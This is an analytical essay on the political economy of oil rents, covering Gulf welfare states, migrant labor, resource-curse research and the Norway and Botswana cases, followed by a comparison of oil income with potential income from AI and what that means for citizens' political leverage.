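Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when an organized mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Oil matters because it lets a ruler pay for both an army and welfare. Suppose two rulers each face a rebellion that costs 40 to fight, and each could drain its support by spending 20 on schools and clinics. A ruler with revenue of 50 has only 10 left after paying the army, so he would have to raise taxes during the rebellion to fund them. A ruler with revenue of 100 can pay for both and have 40 left. In the inequality p × L > C, the rebellion raises p, the chance of a catastrophic loss, and oil makes the concession's cost, C, easier to afford.

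To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world where a serious movement against the regime had appeared since 1950 with weighted mixes of countries that had followed a similar path until then but had no such movement. In oil-rich countries whose rebels wanted to take over the central government, secondary-school enrollment over the next 15 years averaged about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and health care became more equal. There was no such consistent improvement where rebels wanted to secede or where the country had no oil.

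The enrollment result is based on nine countries, and rebellions don't occur at random. The effect appeared only when the movement was left-wing, perhaps because only left-wing movements demanded the kind of spending that could satisfy them. The effect disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid. Those sums were much smaller, so this may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume the result holds for every kind of rent.

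Drago and Laine doubt that a government frightened into generosity will stay generous. Oman is evidence against them, because its public services are still generous even though its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think such benefits last partly because taking them away would give opponents something to rally around. This explanation only works if rulers still fear opponents, so it doesn't answer Drago and Laine's other worry, that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. Welfare also didn't replace force, as repression rose after threats from opponents in every group of countries that Eibl and Hertog studied.

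### What Gulf citizens can get

Kuwait fits rentier state theory poorly. Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that the country's dependence on oil suggested it was becoming more autocratic, but that its politics looked nothing like that. Kuwaitis elected an assembly that could question ministers and force them out, although the emir, the hereditary ruler, chose the prime minister.

In *A Nation of Bureaucrats*, Herb (2009) traces the Kuwaiti assembly's reputation for obstructing private business to the interests of its voters. Private companies in Kuwait pay little tax and employ few citizens, so most citizens gain little when those companies grow. Their pay comes from the state, and the assembly defended state employees' interests. Emirati citizens had little political voice, so policy in the United Arab Emirates followed the interests of investors, above all the ruling families, who wanted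 a more diversified economy. Both countries had plenty of oil, so oil can't explain the difference. Kuwaiti voters got the economic policy they wanted although the economy hardly needed their work, which is some evidence that votes give citizens leverage that doesn't depend on their labor.

Kuwait's assembly could not stop the emir from closing it. In May 2024 Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, blaming political deadlock, dissolved the assembly five weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had closed it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and each time it came back. The assembly's main financial leverage was its refusal to renew a law allowing the government to borrow, which had lapsed in 2017. The government issued a new borrowing law by decree in March 2025. England's seventeenth-century kings could also dismiss Parliament, but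 they then had to find money without it, whereas Kuwait's emir had oil revenue and one of the world's largest state investment funds.

Gulf rulers have often responded to protest by spending more on their citizens. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, salaries and jobs, including 60,000 posts in the interior ministry. Oman promised 50,000 jobs after demonstrations there. Qatar raised its citizens' public-sector pay by 60% even though it had no serious protests. Demands for political power were less successful. The Emirates arrested activists who had called for an elected parliament with real authority. In Bahrain, which has much less oil, crowds demanded constitutional change, and the government crushed the protests with support from Saudi troops and Emirati police. Protesters achieved the most in Kuwait,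 where the prime minister resigned that November after they stormed the parliament building.

These concessions fit Eibl and Hertog's account, except that most of the rulers in 2011 faced no organized movement like the one that threatened Oman. They may have learned to pay before such a movement formed.

Gray's revision of rentier theory, "late rentierism", holds that Gulf rulers can avoid democracy but can't ignore society, because every government needs some legitimacy and none can afford unlimited repression. Gulf rulers also face pressures that the older theory left out. The Saudi population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, and oil income per person never returned to its 1970s level. Rulers responded with weak legislatures, more consultation and plans to create jobs outside oil. Gray is probably right that they have to respond, but his theory is hard to test because almost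 any concession counts as responsiveness and he doesn't specify the minimum a ruler must concede.

Some Gulf monarchies now tax their citizens. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates introduced a 5% value-added tax in January 2018, and Bahrain and Oman followed. The Saudi king softened the change with a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals, about $270, for state employees. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, the government stopped the allowance and tripled the tax to 15%. Saudis gained no elected legislature in return. This is a weak test of the fiscal contract, because foreigners also pay the tax and it is easy to overlook in shop prices. Oman's planned income tax, due in 2028 at 5% on incomes above about $109,000, will be more visible but will apply to only around 1% of the population.

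Gulf citizens can usually get a larger share of the oil money when their rulers are nervous or rich, but they have had much less success gaining the power to stop a ruler from later reducing that share.

### Needed without rights

Foreigners do most of the Gulf's private-sector work, and Beblawi described them as "part of the labor force but not of the society". *The Wages of Oil* notes that governments let companies recruit from very poor countries, which keeps private wages low. *Arab Gulf States* (2014), a paper on policies to replace foreign staff with citizens, traces the reliance on foreign workers to the decades after the Second World War, when oil money expanded these states faster than their small and poorly trained populations could staff them.

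Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a foreigner needs a local sponsor to work. Beblawi describes citizens who lent their names to foreign tradesmen and professionals in return for a share of their earnings. For most laborers the sponsor is the employer, and for decades many couldn't change jobs without the employer's permission. Foreigners didn't gain rights as the economy came to rely on them. Beblawi found that restrictions on their careers and political integration tightened between the 1960s and the richer 1970s. A likely reason is that citizenship had become a claim on the oil money, so existing citizens would have had to share it with every new one.

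If all foreign workers stopped work at once, cities like Dubai and Doha would stop functioning. But these workers have little leverage because each is easy to replace and can be deported for striking. Suppose a general strike by foreign workers would cut output outside the oil industry by 80%, but has only a 1% chance of holding. The expected loss is 0.8% of that output, so a government weighing only this loss would refuse a demand that cost even 1%. Governments have also shown that they can do without whole nationalities. In 1990, after Yemen declined to back the coalition against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia withdrew the special status that let Yemenis live and work there without a sponsor. Several hundred thousand left within months, and employers recruited elsewhere.

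Much of the improvement in migrant workers' position has come through other people's efforts. Qatar dropped the rule requiring an employer's permission to change jobs in 2020 and soon afterwards set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275. Since it won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, foreign journalists and trade unions had been pressing it, and it had faced a complaint at the International Labour Organization. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have also loosened their rules on changing jobs. REF, the British government's assessment of university research, published a statement crediting Hertog's work with contributing to that change. Universities write these statements to show their own influence, but economic advice plausibly did more here than strikes, since a government that wants efficient companies has its own reasons to let workers change jobs.

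Foreign workers also reduce citizens' leverage. In 1953 most Saudi employees of the oil company Aramco went on strike, and the king banned strikes three years later. A strike by Saudis in most private industries today would be weaker because the workforce is mostly foreign and employers can easily bring in more workers. Labor-replacing AI would weaken strikes in much the same way.

The government also decides who is a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. The government let many of these women keep their salaries and pensions, but it can withdraw this concession.

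## Whether oil money weakens democracy, and how Norway and Botswana escaped

The political resource curse is the claim that dependence on income from natural resources makes a government less democratic or less accountable. The Gulf monarchies fit the claim but don't prove it, because hereditary rulers governed them before anyone found oil there. Researchers have published hundreds of studies on the question since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). They disagree partly because "oil hinders democracy" can mean that oil states are less democratic than other states, that a state becomes less democratic after it gets oil, or that oil helps an existing dictatorship survive. The evidence is strongest for the last claim.

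### Comparing oil states with other states

When Michael Ross began the modern debate, most of the evidence on oil and democracy came from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian whether it had oil or not. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) widened the comparison to 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and tried to predict the score from conditions five years earlier, including fuel and mineral exports as a share of GDP, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, and the democracy score itself.

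Oil reliance at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points. Equal reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits rentier theory because farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private owners.

Oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Within five years, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per person started at $800, but by only 0.16 if it started at $8,000.

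Ross proposed three explanations for how oil could weaken democracy. In the rentier effect, oil money lets governments tax less, spend more on patronage and keep independent groups from forming. In the repression effect, it pays for stronger security forces. In the modernization effect, oil makes a country richer without the schooling and specialized jobs that give people bargaining power against elites. He found at least limited support for all three.

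To test the first two, Ross added measures such as tax revenue and military spending to his calculation and checked how much of oil's apparent effect they accounted for. The share of government revenue that came from taxes accounted for 17%, government consumption for 7% and military spending for 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained, and Ross called the test crude. The tax result is relevant to the fiscal contract because it suggests that lower taxes explain only about a sixth of oil's apparent harm to democracy.

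When Ross allowed for the possibility that the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula were undemocratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

### Following one country over time

Comparing countries with and without oil can exaggerate oil's effect on democracy, because the countries may have differed before any oil was produced. Suppose one country has oil and has scored 2 for democracy for a century, while its neighbor has no oil and has scored 8 for just as long. If the first country already scored 2 before it drilled its first well, oil did not cause the 6-point gap.

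Economists deal with this problem by using country fixed effects. Each country gets its own baseline, which captures its permanent characteristics, and the analysis uses only departures from that baseline. NYU Development Research Institute's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes the method as a way of accounting for a country's history, institutions and culture. Ross had tried it in 2001 and reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance, as did every other predictor except income and the previous democracy score. The method can also hide a real effect, because most of oil's effect on a country that produced it throughout the period becomes part of that country's baseline.

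The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to get around this in 2011 by collecting data back to 1800, so they could observe countries before they had oil. They graphed the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose together, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no sign of a resource curse in statistical models that covered up to 163 countries and used fixed effects.

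The choice of oil measure also affects the answer. Ross's 2001 paper measured dependence on oil, as oil exports divided by GDP. If two countries each export $1,000 of oil per person, but one has a GDP of $2,000 per person and the other $40,000, the first is 50% dependent and the second 2.5%. A corrupt government that keeps its country poor therefore makes it look more dependent, even if oil had nothing to do with the corruption. The economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that conflict and bad institutions lead to dependence, according to a summary by the NYU Development Research Institute.

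Most later researchers prefer to measure abundance, the value of the oil and gas produced per person. This measure can be biased the other way, because rich democracies invest more in finding and pumping oil, which can make oil look better for democracy than it is. Studies of dependence are therefore more likely to find a curse than studies of abundance are.

### The nationalizations of the 1970s

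Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that most of those two centuries were uninformative because few governments were living on oil rents yet. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the rents from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

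Andersen and Ross compared how often countries became democratic before and after this change:

| Oil and gas income per person | Yearly rate of transition to democracy, 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the post-1980 rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic at some point in those 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer and 15% for a major producer. The rate of democratization hardly changed after 1980 for oil producers as a group, but it more than doubled for other dictatorships. Oil seems to have helped dictators survive a wave of democratization that removed many others from power.

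This also explains Haber and Menaldo's graphs. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, so oil seems harmless if you look only at them, but other countries democratized further and faster.

When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to differ before and after 1980, the effect after 1980 was negative even with fixed effects. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break to 1984 raised this to 4.7 points, so the estimate isn't precise, and they chose the break after seeing how the data behaved. They also acknowledge that they can't prove the nationalizations caused the change. Oil prices jumped sharply twice in the 1970s, which would have enriched these governments even without nationalization.

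### Later tests

Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) pooled earlier studies and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy that varied a good deal between regions and institutions. Pooling reduces the influence of any one odd result but can't remove a bias that most of the studies share. For example, dictatorships are more likely to have gaps in their statistics, and researchers usually drop incomplete cases, so their samples contain too many democracies. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights.

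Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied countries one at a time, starting from the year each country's oil discoveries peaked, which depends more on geology than on politics. They expected rulers to tighten control after the peak to hold on to the remaining oil. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no such peak but had similar economies and democracy scores over the previous decade. They then ran the same test on the comparison countries, as if those had also had a peak, to see how often an equally large gap in democracy scores appeared by chance. They discarded three of their 15 cases because no mix matched well.

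In the remaining 12 countries, democracy scores were on average 8% lower than in the comparison mixes. Cameroon ended up at −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison mix scored 6. In Brazil the loss disappeared within about ten years. Gabon did better than its comparison mix, but only after strikes and violent demonstrations in 1990 forced political reforms. Only India and Colombia were highly democratic beforehand, and Masi and Ricciuti found no effect in either.

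The comparisons are sometimes strange. Spain makes up 88% of the mix for Colombia. The mix for Vietnam is 36% Bulgaria, which became democratic when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Vietnam might well have remained a one-party state even without oil.

### Where oil may help democracy

The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in his 2008 book *Crude Democracy* that oil can also make democracy safer. In very unequal countries, the rich fear that a poor majority will vote to tax them heavily, so they support coups. If oil pays for schools and pensions, the majority has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. But oil also makes power more valuable to whoever seizes it.

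A simple inequality, which is much cruder than Dunning's own model, shows how the two effects compete. Suppose voters want public spending that would cost the rich S if they had to pay for all of it. Let R be the oil rent, k the fraction of the rent that coup plotters could keep for themselves, and K the cost of a coup. The rich leave democracy alone when

max(S − R, 0) + kR < K

The first term is the tax the rich would escape through a coup, and the second is the oil money they would gain. Let S be 20% of national income, K be 12% and k be one half. With no oil, a coup gains the rich 20%, which is more than K, so they attempt it. With rents of 20%, they already pay no tax and a coup would gain them only 10%, so they don't. With rents of 60%, a coup would gain them 30%, so they attempt it again. With these numbers, democracy is safe only when rents are between 16% and 24% of national income.

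Dunning's best evidence comes from Latin America, one of the most unequal regions in the world. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, he found that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without. Venezuela held competitive elections from 1958 onward while military governments took over much of the continent.

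Venezuela also shows how this protection can fail. Falling oil prices in the 1980s led to spending cuts and riots, and voters abandoned the old parties. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, took control of the state oil company and used the next boom to pay for popular social programs while he weakened the courts and the press. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, ruled as an autocrat. In Dunning's account, the rich tolerate democracy because it costs them little, so they may stop when the oil money runs short.

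### Institutions as the deciding factor

Norway and Botswana are the usual exceptions. The key question in van der Ploeg's *Natural Resources* (2011) is why they succeeded where other resource-rich countries failed. Both relied heavily on resources. In Ross's lists for 1995, Norway's fuel exports were 13% of GDP, slightly above Iran's share, and Botswana's mineral exports were 35%, the highest in the world.

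In a 2006 model by the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik, ambitious people choose between producing things and grabbing resource income through corruption or political favors. Where courts and officials are honest, grabbing pays badly and a windfall gives producers more resources, but where they are dishonest, a windfall draws talented people out of production.

They tested this on the economic growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources as primary exports divided by national income, and rated institutions from 0 to 1 for things like the rule of law and the risk that the government would seize property. Their estimate of how growth changed with resources was

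−14.3 + 15.4 × institutional quality

For a country rated 0.5, this comes to −6.6, so resource exports larger by 10% of national income went with about 0.7 percentage points less growth a year. The negative association disappeared at a rating of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

These results concern growth rather than democracy, and measuring dependence exaggerates the resource curse in poor countries. The ratings also date from well into the period, so good institutions may partly have resulted from growth. Masi and Ricciuti's finding about India and Colombia supports a similar conclusion about democracy. Ahmadov's results complicate it a little, because the broader set of economic and political institutions seemed to matter more than whether a country had previously been democratic. That would help explain why forty years of elections didn't protect Venezuela.

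### Norway

Norway had a constitution from 1814, governments answerable to parliament from 1884, votes for nearly all adult men and women by 1913, and an established civil service. Oil companies found the first big field in its waters only in 1969, so rulers had no chance to use oil money to prevent democracy. Parliament and the ministries decided how to manage the oil and took most of the rent for the state. Oil companies in Norway pay 78% tax on their profits, and the state also owns large shares of the fields.

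Since 1996, Norway's government has put its net oil income into a fund that the central bank invests entirely abroad. This keeps oil money from pushing up wages and the currency so much that other exporters can't compete, a problem economists call Dutch disease. The money returns only when parliament votes to transfer some of it to cover the gap between non-oil revenue and spending.

A rule adopted in 2001 limits the transfer to the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over time. Parliament first assumed this was 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. If oil brings in an extra 100 billion kroner, the government can spend about 3 billion more each year indefinitely, instead of 100 billion at once. This leaves politicians little extra money to win votes with during an oil boom.

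The Norwegian government can't spend the oil money directly, so it still has to tax its citizens. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25% value-added tax on most purchases, so they see what they pay and have power over revenue, both of which the fiscal contract requires. Kuwait also has a huge state fund, but its citizens pay no income tax and its emir can close the assembly. Alaska pays some of its oil fund's income directly to residents, whereas Norway spends what it draws from its fund through the ordinary budget.

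The spending rule is a political guideline that a majority in parliament could drop, and governments have spent more than 3% of the fund in bad years such as 2020. The rule lasts because the main parties and their voters keep supporting it, so the fund is more a result of Norway's democracy than a cause of it. The rule slows the state's growing reliance on the fund but doesn't cap it. At the end of 2024 the fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner (about $1.7 trillion), or 3.5 million kroner per inhabitant. Three percent of the fund is around 590 billion kroner a year, more than a fifth of the national budget. If the fund keeps growing faster than the economy, taxpayers will supply a shrinking share of the state's money even if every government follows the rule.

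### Botswana

When Botswana became independent in 1966, it was one of the poorest countries in the world, with 12 kilometers of paved road and 22 citizens who had graduated from university. Over the next three decades, its income per person grew faster than any other country's. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, economists who study institutions, explained this growth in a paper they first circulated in 2001.

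One explanation of how Botswana escaped begins before colonial rule. Tswana chiefs discussed major decisions at a public assembly, the *kgotla*, where commoners could criticize them. Britain took little interest in the territory and left these customs largely intact. Most of the politicians who took over at independence owned cattle, so they gained from secure property and access to export markets. Diamonds then brought in enough money that no powerful group wanted to risk a conflict.

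Acemoglu and his co-authors also credit Botswana's leaders. The first president, Seretse Khama, came from the chiefly family of the Bangwato, and the first major diamond mine lay in Bangwato territory. His government gave the mineral rights to the nation, which removed a likely cause of conflict between regions.

The account is persuasive, but it rests on a single country with several possible causes, so nobody can tell whether Botswana would have done as well with the assemblies but without Khama, or with both but without diamonds. Some citizens also lost out. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had unlawfully removed San people, members of a small and poor minority, from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve.

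The Botswana Democratic Party won every election for nearly six decades, so no one knew whether it would hand over control of the diamond money if it lost. It lost in October 2024, when diamond sales had slumped, the economy was shrinking, and more than a quarter of the workforce had no job. The party won around 30% of the vote but fell from 38 seats to 4 out of 61, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had finished counting.

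Kuwait's government also depends largely on rents, but its emir never faces a vote, whereas Botswana's constitution required the person who controlled the rents to face election. The ruling party's defeat is evidence that voters can remove a government that depends little on taxing them. But they did so only once the money was running out, which fits Ross's finding that people demand a say when they get a worse deal. It is unclear how much control they had while diamonds were selling well.

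### How large the effect is, and for which states

Oil hinders democracy most in countries that are not yet democratic. Since about 1980, oil-producing dictatorships have become democratic less than half as often as other dictatorships, and big producers about a fifth as often. Masi and Ricciuti cite the economist Kevin Tsui, who similarly found that larger oil discoveries slowed transitions to democracy but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic.

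Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries since the mid-1980s, and perhaps 4.5% within the authoritarian ones. Oil could still halve a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming democratic. Countries rarely change their form of government, so halving that small chance barely affects the overall variation, though it can mean decades more of dictatorship.

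Treisman (2010), in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, argues that even large increases in mineral income have little effect on democracy where the oil industry is well established. This agrees with Ross's 2001 estimates, in which the first billions from oil harmed democracy most.

Oil probably prolongs dictatorship, though the evidence comes mainly from the decades since 1980 and depends on a disputed choice of method. There is much less reason to think that oil destroys established democracies. Andersen and Ross say it has no average effect on them, and some studies find that it makes them more stable.

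Democracy scores, however, can miss a loss of accountability in a country that still holds elections. Masi and Ricciuti describe a study of Brazilian towns in which windfalls of government revenue increased corruption, strengthened incumbents and lowered the quality of politicians. In another study, people in São Tomé, an island state off West Africa, perceived almost 10% more corruption after an oil discovery was announced than people in Cape Verde, which had no oil.

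The reassuring evidence about democracies also comes from countries whose governments still needed most people to work. Norway was the most oil-reliant rich democracy on Ross's 1995 list, but its fuel exports were 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait.

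## How income from AI differs from income from oil

The evidence from oil states is useful only to the extent that income from AI behaves like income from oil. The AI and oil industries both need enormous investment before they earn anything, both are controlled by a handful of organizations, and both earn far more than they pay in wages.

Cullen Hendrix, a political scientist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compares AI economies to oil states in *For What AI Could Do to Democracies, Look to the Petrostates* (Foreign Policy, 2026). He predicts that politics and society in an AI economy will resemble those of Qatar, Saudi Arabia or Russia, according to *AI에 휩쓸려 구시대로 회귀?* (roughly, "Swept up by AI and back to a bygone era?"), a column in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The column explains that oil and gas provide about 40% of Qatar's GDP but only 2% of its jobs,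 and foreigners do most of those, so citizens have little part in production and little say.

Hendrix expects societies to become richer. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* is more pessimistic based on the example of oil states, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live well but have little political power.

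Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, but revenue shares are a poor warning sign. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and compares this with about 30% from oil in Norway and about a third from mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and Congo get nearly the same share of revenue from natural resources but are governed very differently.

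The differences between oil and AI affect citizens in both directions:

| | Oil | AI | Citizens' leverage compared with an oil state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Under one state's soil | Models can move, and companies can build data centers in many countries | Mixed |
| Buyers | Mostly foreign | Many of them domestic businesses | Mixed |
| Price | Jumps up and down | Has mostly fallen | Weaker if income is steadier |
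| Supply | Runs out | Doesn't run out, but needs constant investment | Weaker |
| What it can replace | Taxes | Taxes, workers, officials and soldiers | Weaker |
| Existing institutions | Often weak | Broad taxes and, in most leading countries, elections | Stronger |
| Sellers | Often one state company | Several competing developers, but few chip makers | Stronger if competition removes the rent |

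### Oil stays where it is

Kuwait's government could take over its oil industry in the 1970s because the foreign companies couldn't take the oil with them. An AI developer can train a model in one country, copy it to another and sell it in a third. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the limits of comparing AI to oil, since oil is found only in certain places, whereas the industry presents AI as something every country can "grow".

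A government that seized a foreign company's data center would get a building full of chips that go out of date within a few years, and the developer could refuse to supply new models. Most governments therefore can't get rich from AI the way the Gulf monarchies did from oil. They will still need their citizens' taxes, so citizens will keep some leverage. But AI companies can leave much more easily than workers can, which gives the companies more bargaining power in Bates and Lien's model.

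For most countries, a closer parallel may be the Middle East before the oil industry was nationalized, when Western companies owned it and kept most of the rent. Yew and colleagues make this comparison, noting that three American companies control two thirds of the global cloud computing market and that OpenAI is building data centers in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. A country that only buys AI from abroad could lose jobs without gaining the rent. Its government would still depend on its citizens, but they would have less income to tax.

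Data centers are harder to move than models. In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026) also compares AI with oil, but he thinks local people have leverage because the industry needs land, water, electricity and local permission. In a Gallup survey he cites, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and 48% of all respondents opposed it strongly. Holmes warns that the government could remove this leverage by buying land compulsorily, overriding local planning decisions or using emergency powers over the electricity grid. Local leverage is also weaker if another county offers a similar site, because a refusal may then delay the company by only a few months.

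### Selling to businesses at home

Foreign refineries will buy Kuwait's oil even if Kuwaitis are poor. AI companies earn much of their income from banks, hospitals and shops in their own countries, which need customers with money. The companies therefore have some interest in the population's prosperity, though Holmes thinks exports, government purchases, credit or transfers could make up for lost household spending.

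AI sold to domestic businesses would displace their workers. Oil companies never offered a cheaper way to do a teacher's or a clerk's job, and Gulf governments used oil money to hire more of both. Norwegian employers still needed workers after their government started collecting oil rents. Labor-replacing AI could reduce both the government's need for taxes on wages and employers' need for workers.

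### Unsteady prices and limited reserves

In *Is US facing resource curse?*, the Harvard economist Frankel lists four ways natural resources can hold back an economy. Unstable prices discourage investment, and an export boom can cause Dutch disease by pushing up the currency. Resources can lead to political instability, even civil war, and encourage corruption that entrenches autocrats and oligarchs. In a sample of 113 countries, those with half their exports in fuels and minerals grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly between 1970 and 2024 than countries without resources.

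AI need not cause the first two problems, unstable prices and an overvalued currency. Oil rose from $64 to $106 a barrel in a year, largely because of the war Israel and the United States launched against Iran, according to QOSHE's *The New Resource Curse* (2026). The price of using AI has mostly fallen. A major AI exporter could still end up with an overvalued currency, but AI might also make its other exporters more productive. But income from AI might be unstable in other ways. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 to $581.7 billion, according to ORF (2026), an Indian research institute, and investment that rises this fast can also collapse.

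Steadier income would help economic growth but could weaken citizens' leverage. Botswana's voters removed their ruling party during a slump in diamond sales, and *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* links shrinking oil output to democratization more generally. A government whose AI income keeps growing may never face that pressure.

Drago and Laine point out that a state can't run out of AI, so it has less reason than an oil state to develop other industries. Oil states know their income will shrink. Soliman (2026) writes in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that the Gulf states are investing in AI because their revenue and influence from crude oil are already starting to diminish.

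In an online discussion of their essays, Drago and Laine quote the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Peru, which lived partly on exports of guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer. The government abolished a tax in 1855 and borrowed heavily, as though the guano would last forever, then defaulted in 1876. A government living on AI would have a better reason to treat the income as permanent.

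Rent can disappear before a resource runs out, though. Centeno also notes that by 1900 Chile's government was getting half its revenue from nitrate and iodine. Chile still had plenty of nitrate when chemists learned to make it from nitrogen in the air, and the industry collapsed after the First World War. A state could lose its AI income in the same way if foreign companies overtook its own, so keeping its other taxes and industries would be wise.

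### Replacing officials and soldiers

Oil money makes a state more capable mainly by paying more people, so an oil-rich ruler still has to find people to run the state. The Gulf monarchies hired foreign engineers and teachers, and in 2011 Bahrain's rulers relied on police and soldiers who were willing to put down protests. AI could supply many of these skills directly. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that AI could make a state more capable while making the state less dependent on people.

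Some governments already plan to hand much of their work to AI. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky reports that a Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and Gunitsky argues that AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. That staff would have leverage of its own, but most citizens would not belong to it.

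One critic of Drago and Laine thinks they overemphasize economic effects that are weak or slow, and that people are more likely to lose control through AI-enabled coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine reply that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. If the critic is right, the comparison with oil understates the danger, because no oil state has been able to do without soldiers.

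### Countries that already have taxes and elections

Many oil states had weak institutions when they began earning oil income. The United States and most other countries with leading AI companies already tax wages, profits and spending, and hold competitive elections. China, the main exception, has a broad tax system but no competitive elections.

Guyana, which started producing oil in 2019, is a recent test of whether an existing democracy can withstand a windfall. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics in the ways the political resource curse suggests. This is encouraging because they describe the country as institutionally fragile, but the evidence covers only a few years.

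Another critic in the discussion objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to show what institutions can do. Drago and Laine answered by quoting the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions, so states that depend on the same export come to resemble each other. Karl made an exception for countries that had done significant state building before the export began. That exception covers nearly all the leading AI countries, so her theory supports the intelligence curse less than Drago and Laine suggest.

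AI could weaken existing tax systems in a way that oil did not. Peru's government abolished a tax, whereas falling wages would shrink the revenue from an income tax on workers even if a government wanted to keep it. No rich democracy has gone through this.

### Who would collect the rent

About 90% of oil states were authoritarian between 2000 and 2021, compared with roughly 80% of countries with the most state-dominated economies and 70% of poor countries. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, from Stanford's CDDRL, summarizes political scientist Lucan Way's explanation that resources are concentrated in all three kinds of country, which leaves few people strong enough to oppose the ruler. If Way is right, the political effect of AI depends heavily on whether a small group collects most of the income from it.

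Competition could prevent this. A developer can charge no more than the next-best model costs plus what its own model's advantage is worth to the customer. Suppose a free model costs a customer $1 per task to run, and the leading model also costs $1 to run but does work worth $3 more. Its developer can charge up to $4 per task and collect $3 in rent. If the free model improves until the difference is worth only 50 cents, the rent falls to 50 cents.

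Some evidence suggests this competition is strong. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. A short lag limits what developers can charge for older capabilities, but customers may still pay a lot for the newest ones.

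The market for models is nonetheless concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of businesses' use of models through paid interfaces, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. OpenAI's share had been 50% at the end of 2023. With 77% of the market, these three companies could keep prices high, but the rapid change in their shares suggests that customers can switch.

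So far, chip makers have earned the clearest rents. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Competition between model developers doesn't reduce this profit, and may increase it, because the developers all bid for the same chips. Nvidia's margins could fall if rivals catch up, but designing and making advanced chips takes years.

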